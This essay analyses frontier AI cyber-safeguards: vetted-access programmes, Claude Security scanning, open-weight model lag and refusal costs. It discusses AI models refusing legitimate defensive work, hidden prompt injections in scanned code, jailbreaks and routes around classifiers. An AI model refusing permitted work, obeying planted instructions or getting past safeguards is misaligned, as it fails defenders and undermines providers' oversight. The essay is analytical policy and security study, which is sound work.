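Defenders lose some privacy when they are monitored, because records of security work can contain private code, passwords and descriptions of unrepaired flaws. Some companies therefore have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store their requests and answers. In the spring, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded these companies. In November, techtipsy, the engineer whose one-line repair Claude Code blocked, complained that applicants still had to give up any exemption from data retention. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable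 or Mythos models can now keep it for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control.

Joining Daybreak doesn't give a customer zero retention. In April, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might not be available without some visibility into their use, particularly through other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose. A customer with zero retention can now use GPT-6 Cyber through the API, but only with an additional arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

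### Who is left out

Independent researchers can't apply for either company's offensive tier. At OpenAI they also can't get looser safeguards on the newest models, because Blue doesn't include those safeguards. If a lone penetration tester registers a business, Anthropic still requires the business to have two certified testers, an accreditation of its own, or another accepted proof. A new firm has the same difficulty, even if its staff are highly skilled.

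Access can also depend on location. OpenAI's troubleshooting page says Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Governments can impose limits too. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that a US directive in June barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

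Most of these rules have sensible reasons. An organisation is easier to check than a person, has more to lose, and can supervise its staff. But the rules are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in April that it shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI promised clear, objective criteria, but whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly is a matter of judgement. Any provider that grants access by approval has to make such decisions, even if it automates them.

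Other defenders choose not to verify their identity. techtipsy, an engineer, objected to having to show a passport to protect a service they already control, and used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, to confirm the flaw and check the repair. For such defenders, A in F − max(P, A) is the open-weight model's success rate, and offering verification doesn't raise P. A criminal who avoids identity checks can use the same model.

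### Delays and remaining refusals

Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours, and suggests that published work tied to a particular organisation matters a lot. Anthropic aims to review Red Team Access applications in two weeks but says that high demand slows them. It sets no target for Specialized Access.

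A two-day wait is reasonable for planned work but far too long during an attack. Goller thinks Daybreak Blue solves the problem that left Hugging Face's investigators without a leading model, but it does so only for teams that enrolled beforehand. OpenAI's programme already covered malware analysis in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in.

Approved users still get refusals too. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then available only to OpenAI's most thoroughly vetted customers, failed to complete 42.7% of the advanced requests in the August test. OpenAI warns approved users that the model may refuse their requests and that checks outside the model may block or reroute them. Anthropic also expects some blocks on permitted work in every tier, and in its September email it offers a form for reporting them. These reports can improve the classifier later, but that may not help a user who needs an answer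 the same day.

Some blocks are administrative. Anthropic ties approval to one organisation account, so an employee who signs in through another account gets the ordinary safeguards. If an organisation using the API exceeds its limit on Red Team or Specialized users, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within that limit.

### False and stolen credentials

A photo ID and a selfie make it hard to apply under an invented name, but they reveal little about the applicant's intentions. A dishonest employee of a real testing firm has a genuine ID, perhaps genuine certificates, and an employer that meets every condition. Companies also vouch for parts of their own applications, such as their security controls. Background checks, which Anthropic requires for its two higher tiers, may exclude people with a criminal record but won't identify someone about to commit a first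 offence.

Approval also makes an account more valuable to steal. Thieves usually use a fake website to trick the user into typing a password. A physical security key is a good defence against this because it won't work for the wrong site, but it doesn't help if malware takes over a computer where the user is already signed in. API keys are also a weak point because anyone who copies one can use it from elsewhere. If they are replaced every seven days, a stolen key works for at most a week, which is still plenty of time to write an exploit. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on December 15, 2026, and it already requires users of the higher tiers to turn them off.

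OpenAI and Anthropic explain their rules in detail, but their descriptions of the programmes give no figures for applications, approvals, rejections or misuse, so their frequency is unknown. In April OpenAI announced plans to expand its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but this is not a count of the users it has approved. The number of approved accounts that the companies later closed for abuse would be especially useful, although it would exclude abuse they never noticed.

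### When access disappears

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Users can also lose access without doing anything suspicious. In the forum thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reports that OpenAI removed their access in July because their paid plan had lapsed, and that verification kept failing after they bought a new one. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user approved since April reports that their work email address didn't meet OpenAI's new security requirements. The user describes opening a personal account on the advice of OpenAI's support staff, passing the identity check, and then seeing a message that the account might be ineligible.

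The largest known disruption came in August 2026. *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, posted on August 19, reports that a user lost Blue access that day with no change to the account, and that several other verified users seemed to have the same problem. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* describes a user who lost access without warning after using the programme for more than a month. When this user tried to verify again, they were told the account was ineligible.

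OpenAI replied on its help page that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. "This was our error," it wrote, and apologised. The wording suggests that the faulty process had approved people without a proper check, and that OpenAI deliberately removed their access when it found out. If so, some of them may have been ineligible from the start, while others were legitimate researchers who suddenly lost a tool they used for their work. OpenAI didn't say on the page how many accounts lost access.

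OpenAI invited the affected users to reapply under its current rules but didn't guarantee they would regain access. At the time, according to the same page, verification allowed no retries or appeals. By late November the company was allowing some people a second attempt, but its support staff still couldn't overrule a rejection or explain the checks behind it.

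## Tools that return findings and patches but give no access to the model

A provider can also help defenders by putting a strong model inside a tool that does one job and returns only the result. On August 21, 2026, Anthropic began running Claude Security, its tool for finding vulnerabilities in a company's code, on Mythos 5. Customers need a Claude Enterprise plan, but Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* that they don't need to join the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's scheme for approved security users. They receive the model's findings but can't ask it for anything else.

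### One scan, from repository to patch

Suppose the online shop has an Enterprise plan. An administrator turns on Claude Security and gives it access to the shop's code repositories. The engineer then groups up to eight of these into a project. According to Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude Security*, Claude reads the code and drafts a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and what they could reach. The engineer can correct the draft and add documents about how the shop runs its software.

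The first scan takes several minutes to several hours. The model follows data through the program, for example from the web address a visitor enters to the database query that fetches an invoice, and looks for weaknesses. Other Claude models may do simple chores such as listing files. Claude then re-examines each suspected flaw to "prove or disprove it", according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*.

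In August, a finding consisted of a weakness category from a public list, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. The current version gives more detail, though Anthropic no longer lists a confidence rating. For the invoice flaw, the engineer would see the faulty lines, how an attacker would reach and exploit them, the conditions the attack requires, its likely impact, and advice on fixing them.

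The engineer doesn't see the model's raw output and can't ask it questions. Each project has a chat, but it runs on a model that staff choose from those their company allows. Clicking "Fix" opens Claude Code, which likewise writes the patch with models the company already has. The engineer reviews the patch, and after it goes into the code, Claude checks the finding again and marks it as fixed.

Anthropic now says only that "a Claude Mythos model" does the scanning, so it is unclear whether customers have moved to Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes that version as better at finding vulnerabilities.

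Anthropic also offers a plugin based on the hosted product's scanning technology, which runs in a customer's own Claude Code with whatever models are available there. The plugin is partly for companies with zero data retention, which the hosted product doesn't support. Those companies can use it to scan their code, but they can use Mythos only if they have separate access to it.

### Partners' tools and OpenAI's scanner

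Anthropic is extending the design to products from other security companies. A customer would work through an interface built for one task, with Mythos 5 running in the background. A repair tool, for example, might return suggested patches but offer no way to request an exploit. In its August announcement, Anthropic didn't name the partners working with Mythos 5. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* listed CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz as companies building the weaker Opus 4.7 into their platforms.

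OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the cloud version of Codex Security. The comparison below draws on two OpenAI documents, the help page *Codex Security* and the developer guide *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*.

| | Claude Security | Codex Security Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Claude Enterprise | ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, Business and Pro |
| Check on a suspected flaw | Claude reviews its own finding in several stages | Codex tries to reproduce the flaw in an isolated environment |
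| Evidence for the user | Code locations, an explanation of the attack, an exploit scenario | Code excerpts, the path through the code, output from the reproduction |
| Patch | The customer's own models write it in Claude Code | Codex Security proposes it |
| Looser safeguards outside the tool | None | None; the included Daybreak Blue access works only inside it |

Codex Security can take the user further towards an exploit. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in March that testing a flaw in a running copy of the customer's system can "enable the creation of working proofs-of-concept". When OpenAI's tools prepare a patch, they also try to add a test that fails before the patch is applied and passes afterwards. This helps the shop's engineer show that the patch works, but the test is also a small demonstration of the flaw.

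OpenAI also sells less restricted versions of these tools. Its *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* lists a plugin that scans and patches code directly in Codex. The plugin's users aren't limited to findings and patches, because they can also give Codex other instructions.

### Why a fixed task should be safer

Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access to the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards something harmful. Someone who can only receive a patch or a security alert has much less to gain.

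A scan gives a thief less control than a conversation does, because the provider sets the task and the thief can't follow up. In a conversation, the thief chooses the question, learns which versions of it the product blocks, and can ask for the next step after each answer.

Misuse is also easier to detect when a tool performs a fixed task. Fable 5's classifiers have to assess requests about almost anything, whereas a check on a scanner's output only has to detect text that doesn't belong in a finding, such as a complete exploit. Honest engineers should therefore trigger fewer false alarms.

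However, the argument depends on a finding being much less useful to an attacker than the model that produced it, which isn't true for some flaws.

### How much work a finding leaves

A thief who knows which web address to visit, and that the shop doesn't check who owns an invoice, can exploit the invoice flaw with a short script that any coding model could write.

A browser flaw usually leaves an attacker much more work to do. OpenAI describes one that its GPT-5.6-Cyber model found in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. V8 wrongly left out a safety check, which could let an attacker read or overwrite memory belonging to other parts of a program. The attacker would generally need a second vulnerability to escape the engine's inner sandbox. GPT-5.6-Cyber found one, but someone who had only the first finding would still have to find a second and combine the two.

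A rough calculation shows how much this difference matters. Let d be the chance that a model finds a flaw and e the chance that a model turns a known flaw into a full exploit. If the two steps are independent, the chance of completing both is

d × e.

Mythos 5 found flaws in 80.0% of targets on OSS-Fuzz and completed 88.4% of the Firefox exploits, so an attacker with unrestricted access would succeed about 71% of the time (0.800 × 0.884). An attacker who had only the scan's findings and used Opus 4.8 without safeguards for the exploit would succeed about 7% of the time (0.800 × 0.088). Using Opus 4.8 for both steps would lower that to about 5%, or 3% based on Anthropic's later figure for how often it finds flaws. The scan would therefore help the attacker a little without providing most of Mythos 5's capability.

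For a flaw like the shop's, e is close to 1 for any model. The attacker would then succeed about 80% of the time with the scan, the same as with unrestricted access to Mythos 5, so the fixed output would not hinder the attacker.

These figures combine two different tests, so only the pattern is informative. The result also depends on the best model the attacker can get for the second step. If that model were as good at exploitation as Opus 5 without safeguards, which completed 52.4% of the Firefox exploits, the 7% would rise to 42%.

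Anthropic reports no test in its announcement or help page of whether Claude Security's findings help people write working exploits. A useful test would be to give people of similar skill the same public models, give half of them the findings as well, and compare how many working exploits each group produced.

### Whose code a customer may scan

Anthropic's terms allow a company to scan only code that it owns and has all necessary rights to scan. They exclude code owned by or licensed from others, including open-source projects "other than those included in your company's codebase(s)". This exception seems to let the shop scan an open-source library that it has built into its website. During an earlier preview, the exception instead covered open-source projects that the customer maintained or actively contributed to.

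Some exception is necessary because most companies build their software partly from open-source code. But if the shop uses a public library to produce its invoices, a flaw in that library also affects every other site that uses it in the same way, so a customer who follows the rule can still learn how to attack those sites.

It is also hard to see how Anthropic could enforce the rule. For code on GitHub, the customer installs an app and chooses which repositories the app can read. For other services, the customer supplies an address and an access token, a kind of password for software. These steps establish that the customer can read the code, but anyone can read open-source code. Anthropic describes no separate check of ownership on its help page.

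The rule therefore seems to work mainly as a contract. Enterprise customers are organisations that could lose their accounts, they pay for the computing each scan uses, and they can't use the hosted product with zero data retention. These conditions should deter a real company from scanning other people's software for flaws to exploit, but they protect less well against a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account.

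A library's maintainers are best placed to repair it, but they are often volunteers without an Enterprise plan. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects.

### Text that reaches the model

Customers can't chat with the scanning model, but they supply most of what it reads. Their code can contain comments in ordinary English, and they can edit the threat model and add documents. Any of this text could influence the scanning model, and some of it is meant to. Nathan Hunstad, director of security at the software company Vanta, told Anthropic that the findings matched Vanta's priorities better after the company wrote its risk policy into the threat model.

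An outsider could exploit this by hiding instructions in a library the shop uses, so that the scanner overlooks a flaw. This would be a prompt injection, with the shop as its victim. Claude's second look at each finding wouldn't catch the flaw, because the scanner would never have reported it.

A dishonest customer might instead try to get the model to return more than a finding. The fixed format makes this harder but can't prevent it alone, because the explanation of how an attack works is free text and could in principle contain an exploit. The product therefore also needs a check on the content. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to verify that the model stays within its intended scope, but it doesn't describe them. Its help page also doesn't cover instructions hidden in scanned code, so it's unclear how well the product resists them.

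### The search that Fable 5 blocked

When Claude Security moved to Mythos 5, Anthropic still wanted Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss. An engineer who asked Fable 5 to look for a subtle flaw might have got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The same engineer could then have run a Claude Security scan and received the finding from Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5.

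The fixed output only partly explains this difference. It gives Anthropic reason to expect that the scan will stop before writing an exploit, but Fable 5's block covered the finding itself, which the scan delivers. If the finding was too dangerous to give Fable 5's customers, Anthropic must have been relying on Claude Security's other conditions, such as the Enterprise plan and the ownership rule.

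It is also possible that Anthropic blocked the search in Fable 5 mainly because a user who had found a flaw could then ask for an exploit. Its later decision to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code fits this explanation better. That decision also removed most of the contradiction, since customers can now request the same search in either product.

### Defensive work that doesn't fit

Claude Security starts from a repository, but many security jobs start from something else. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, had to work from a log of the attack. Neither a code scanner nor a tool that returns only patches can interpret such a log. Investigators also have to change their questions as they learn more, which is hard if they can't converse with the model.

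Claude Security also doesn't fully meet the needs of a team that must confirm a flaw is exploitable. It rates how exploitable each flaw is, but as Anthropic describes the check, the model reviews the flaw without attempting the attack. The rating can therefore miss protections elsewhere in the system. The security company Tenable had 11 experts test Mythos Preview for a month. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model produced many findings, but the experts determined that an attacker could reach and exploit only a fraction of them. Tenable tested an earlier model directly, so its result doesn't measure Claude Security's accuracy.

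*The defender's window is closing* reports that OpenAI's agents reproduced 19.5% of findings in the company's own systems by carrying out the attacks on running software, and that only 0.81% were false positives after this check. Some of the other 80.5% may also be real, since OpenAI had trouble building test environments for some services. Knowing which flaws were reproduced would help a team decide what to repair first.

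A provider could build more tools for these jobs, but a tool for investigating break-ins would have to accept almost any evidence and answer almost any question about it. It would then have many of the same risks as a chat.

OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which security firms such as NCC Group and SpecterOps use the company's models on behalf of their customers. The work can include incident response and penetration testing, and only the approved firm has access to the model. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that by September partners were offering more than 35 products and services based on the company's security models.

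A human tester can ask the shop for written permission and agree with it on which systems to attack. The shop then gets a full penetration test without any access to the model. But it has to hire the tester's firm and wait for its staff, so this is little help to an engineer who discovers a break-in at night and has no contract with the firm.

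## Getting the same help by another route

If one product refuses a request, the customer can try another company's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards. In the formula F − max(P, A), A is the success rate of the user's best alternative. If A is as high as F, the safeguard doesn't lower the user's success rate, however reliably it blocks requests.

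The alternative may be another closed product or an open-weight model. In *MobileCybench*, only the Claude runs met refusals, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 was the only one of five agents to reproduce one of the benchmark's flaws, in the learning platform Moodle. For finding flaws, A is often close to F already, and weaker models matched Fable 5 on the flaws described in Amazon's report of a bypass. The gap between open-weight and closed models matters more for writing exploits and attacking whole networks, which are harder.

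### How far open-weight models trail

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability. It looks for an earlier closed model with scores similar to those of a new open-weight model, and counts the time between their releases. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

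The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what a compiled program does, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model five months older. Only eight of the tasks were at expert level, so the results are weak evidence about the hardest work.

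The higher figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks by itself. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

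The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that also tests models, similarly estimated in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 is on par with Opus 4.6 in security ability. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. The table combines results from their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the American average on ExploitBench that Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

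| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench, flaws exploited far enough to run the attacker's code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 could make progress on many browser flaws but finished no exploit. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the same weakness. It reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable on long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one set of challenges, but that Kimi K3 produced no verified solution in a harder set called FrontierCyber.

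So open-weight models at the time did little to replace the exploit-writing ability that Fable 5's safeguards withheld. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, so it was still a better alternative than Kimi K3 for anyone whose requests got past Opus 4.8's looser safeguards.

The next Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, was much closer to the leading models. Moonshot released it in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than the older ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi as Moonshot supplies it. The first range, a small company network called Doing Life, had antivirus software on every machine and no longer accepted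 weaker login methods.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have.

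Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the results show no advantage for Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic sold only to vetted partners in June. If we use its success rate on Doing Life as F and Kimi's as A, a safeguard that completely blocked this kind of attack would take nothing away from a user who could switch to Kimi.

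AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held. In July it warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now done so, at least on network attacks. The December comparison doesn't show whether the new model has also caught up at writing browser exploits, where Kimi K3 was furthest behind.

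AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model may be weaker as a result, but it still did at least as well as Mythos 5 on these ranges and refused none of AISI's tasks.

### A safeguard that expires

The lag limits how long a safeguard can withhold an ability. Let F(t) be the success rate of the best closed model released by month t, and let L be the lag in months. If an open-weight model is the user's best alternative, then

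A(t) ≈ F(t − L).

A safeguard that completely blocks a task on a new model then removes F(t) − F(t − L) on the day of release, the progress that closed models made in the previous L months. This amount shrinks as open-weight models improve and reaches zero after about L months. For attacks on small networks, this took about four and a half months, from the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24.

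A new safeguard can withhold more even when the lag is shorter, if closed models are improving faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that closed models improve at some task by 3 percentage points a month and the lag is eight months. A safeguard on a new model then withholds 24 points at first. If progress speeds up to 10 points a month and the lag falls to five months, the safeguard withholds 50 points at first, although for a shorter time. That may be roughly what happened in 2026, when the lag narrowed while the leading models made unusually large jumps.

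The formula treats open-weight progress as smooth, but the models improve in separate releases, and the lag can be longer for some skills than for others. Even if the lag averages four to seven months, it could be much longer for the most difficult exploits. In an assessment that Martin quotes, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's leading closed models in 2027.

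### What the alternative costs

Price is unlikely to stop a thief. AISI spent about $42 on each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Martin. If three in ten attempts succeed and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a success on Doing Life costs about $140 including the failures, which is still very little for control of a company's network.

At least one older open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, costs far less to run. In AISI's July tests, a long run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷¹). But attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reason, so repetition won't help if the model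 never gets past a certain step.

These figures use the developers' advertised prices for running a model on somebody else's servers. The company that owns the servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, so a user who wants privacy needs private hardware, which is far more expensive. AsiaOne describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and at one byte each they would fill about 3,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 22 chips, which means three standard eight-chip servers. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour, the 24 chips would cost $96 an hour, or about $2,300 a day.

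Smaller or more heavily compressed models need less hardware. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it rented H200 chips and two newer kinds of chip in the cloud, and ran a version of the model with 8 bits per parameter instead of 16. It compared this version's performance with two of the developer's published scores and found no significant loss.

A state agency, a large criminal group or a bank's security team can easily pay for this. The realistic alternative for a thief working alone or the shop's engineer is a hosted open-weight model. In AISI's tests, the hosted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing.

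### The safety penalty

In an August article on the Hugging Face break-in, Cisco Talos uses "safety penalty" to mean the time and effort that defenders lose when guardrails for the general public block security work. Security teams have come to rely on a few companies' hosted models because most teams can't build or run a comparable model themselves. When a hosted model refuses a request, the analyst has to go back to doing the work by hand. Talos argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. It adds that state-sponsored groups switched to running models on their own computers after providers banned them.

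Talos wants each security team to decide for itself what its AI may do. The team could still have safeguards, but it would set them. The article compares four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model on the team's own hardware or private cloud | No outside company can block a request | Chips can take months to obtain, and few teams have the expertise |
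| A chosen model on rented, managed servers | No hardware to maintain | Dedicated capacity is scarce, and shared servers may bring back the provider's filters |
| A leading hosted model with an automatic fallback | The best model for daily work and an answer after a refusal | The second model may interpret the same request differently |
| A model that an industry pays for and governs jointly | Shared costs | Members must agree on rules, and may all need it at once during a wide attack |

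For most teams, the fallback is the sensible choice. It needs little investment in advance, and Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 showed that a model well behind the leading models can still reconstruct an attack. Some companies had already moved in this direction by September. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals were pushing makers of security products towards using several models and hosting open-weight models themselves.

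A fallback model for investigations has to read text written by attackers, which may contain hidden instructions. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against such instructions. No publicly available attack worked, but when CAISI's automated system kept searching for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for fewer rounds than the closed American models. A team should therefore limit what its fallback model can do, for example by letting it read logs but not change anything.

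An attacker who gives up Fable 5 for an open-weight model loses whatever ability the open-weight model lacks, so Talos overstates its case when it writes that attackers lose nothing. In July that loss was large for anyone who wanted browser exploits, because Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 while the best American models completed about half. Talos's claim that open-weight models have nearly caught up may be true of log analysis, but it was not true of exploit development when the article appeared.

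The argument has become stronger since then. A defender can now use Kimi K3.1 Pro, without applying for access, to attack a copy of their company's network and see how far an intruder could get. It works about as well for this as Mythos 5.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng goes further in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a July newsletter, arguing that open-weight models make defence easier and had "almost caught up" with the leading closed ones. The joint British and American results from the same month contradict this for security. More broadly, Ng argues that people should worry more about using the tool responsibly than about making it safe, as they do with a hammer. But unlike a hammer, which a person has to swing, Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into a weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it a foothold and an instruction.

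A law could also take the alternative away from defenders alone. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models might contain deliberate hidden flaws, but points out that a US ban on them would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. Foreign attackers would have ignored the ban, so it would have lowered A in the formula for American defenders but not for their attackers.

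### What a few months are worth

The main reply to Talos is that a temporary lead is still useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is based on the same idea. If a closed model finds a software flaw in April and the software's maintainers fix it by June, an open-weight model that could have found the flaw in November comes too late to help attackers exploit it.

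How much this helps depends on how fast people install patches. If they patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every two months, 25% are still vulnerable after four months and about 9% after seven. If patching half takes six months, the shares are 63% and 45%. These rates are invented, but hospitals and factories that can't easily shut down their systems are likely to patch slowly, so the same lead protects them less than it protects a web browser that updates itself.

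The lead also has value only if defenders can use the strong models during it. A safeguard that blocks both attackers and engineers delays repairs as well as attacks. The preparation-time argument is therefore a good reason to restrict Mythos 5 while giving it to software maintainers, but a weaker reason to block a maintainer who has no way to get approval. This is one reason access for small teams and individual researchers matters so much.

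Attackers also differ in how well they can use an open-weight model. AISI's simulated attacks begin after the attacker has got into the network, and no human defenders respond to alarms. Martin quotes the institute's warning that these simulations don't show a model "could compromise a well-defended network". AISI also gave the models a working harness and standard hacking tools. A beginner would have to set these up, find a way into the network, and recognise when the model had gone wrong. Safeguards on the best-known products can still stop people who won't do that work.

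That group is probably getting smaller. AISI didn't need to modify Kimi K3.1 Pro or get around any refusals, and coding models can help with the setup. Each convenient new open-weight product raises A for the users who were too unskilled or too lazy to look for an alternative.

### Refusals as information

A block can also help a user directly. In October, the security company CrowdStrike described what it calls guardrail-based vulnerability discovery. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a safeguard meant to keep a model from helping attackers can give defenders a sign of a problem in the code, which they can interpret and act on.

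The idea is plausible because some safeguards respond to what the model detects as well as what the user asks. Anthropic originally wanted Fable 5 to block searches only when they would reveal flaws that other models miss. A classifier that applied this rule perfectly would allow searches of ordinary code and block searches of code with a subtle, serious flaw, so a block would reveal that the flaw exists.

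A blocked review is stronger evidence that a program is flawed if the safeguard rarely blocks reviews of sound programs. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 programs contain a serious flaw, and that a safeguard blocks the review of 60% of the flawed programs and 10% of the sound ones. It then blocks 60 flawed programs and 990 sound ones, so about one blocked program in 18 has a serious flaw, compared with one in 100 overall. A more accurate safeguard that blocked 95% of the flawed programs and 1% of the sound ones would block 95 flawed programs and 99 sound ones, so almost half of the blocked programs would be flawed.

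Honest users want an accurate classifier, but greater accuracy makes its blocks more revealing. A wide safety margin hides more only because the classifier also refuses more harmless work.

Many blocks are poor evidence of a flaw. In *MobileCybench*, Opus 4.8 met refusals in 21 of 52 runs involving a malicious app but only 3 of 44 involving a remote attacker, which suggests that the kind of task mattered a great deal. Opus 5's refusals were almost evenly spread, at 22 of 52 and 20 of 47. A team that treated every refusal as a warning would waste time on requests that merely sounded dangerous. Fable's blocks have probably also become weaker evidence of a flaw since version 5.1, because Anthropic no longer intends to block searches for flaws in source code.

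A provider could hide that a request was flagged by sending it to a weaker model without telling the user. This would usually be a mistake, because an engineer who doesn't know that a weaker model reviewed the code may wrongly conclude that it is safe, and an attacker might notice the drop in answer quality anyway. A visible notice with a general reason is fairer to honest users, provided it doesn't describe what the classifier found. *FORK* (2026), a paper on attackers who read every refusal, lists limiting disclosure as one of a guardrail's aims, along with stopping attacks and letting harmless work continue.

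The provider can avoid the problem for defenders with verified accounts by giving them the finding itself. An unverified maintainer gets only a hint from the block, but can then have a person or another model examine the code. An attacker with the same open-source code can do that too, so when a block gives a hint, withholding the finding differs less from publishing it.

### The limits of checking one request at a time

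CAISI sent 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. The model refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that came without such a statement. A safeguard can block an openly criminal request and still allow the technical work behind it when the user doesn't state the purpose.

People can divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, so even a provider that judged individual requests much better would also have to look for patterns over time and across accounts. It can do this only for its own service, and nobody can do it for a model running on the attacker's own computer.

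## Tests of the safeguards before release

Developers try to get past a product's safeguards before release, and pay others to try, because attackers will do the same if they want abilities that only the guarded product has. A jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes between task-specific jailbreaks, which work for one hacking task, and universal jailbreaks, which work for most or all of them. It worries more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker with one can do large-scale harm without looking for another.

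Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed instead to make them so slow and costly to find that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

For most of its tests, Anthropic wrote realistic attacks, including exploiting vulnerabilities, creating ransomware and breaking into a target system. Its older models could usually complete them, so a failed attempt was evidence that the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked the skill.

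### Undisguised requests and public jailbreaks

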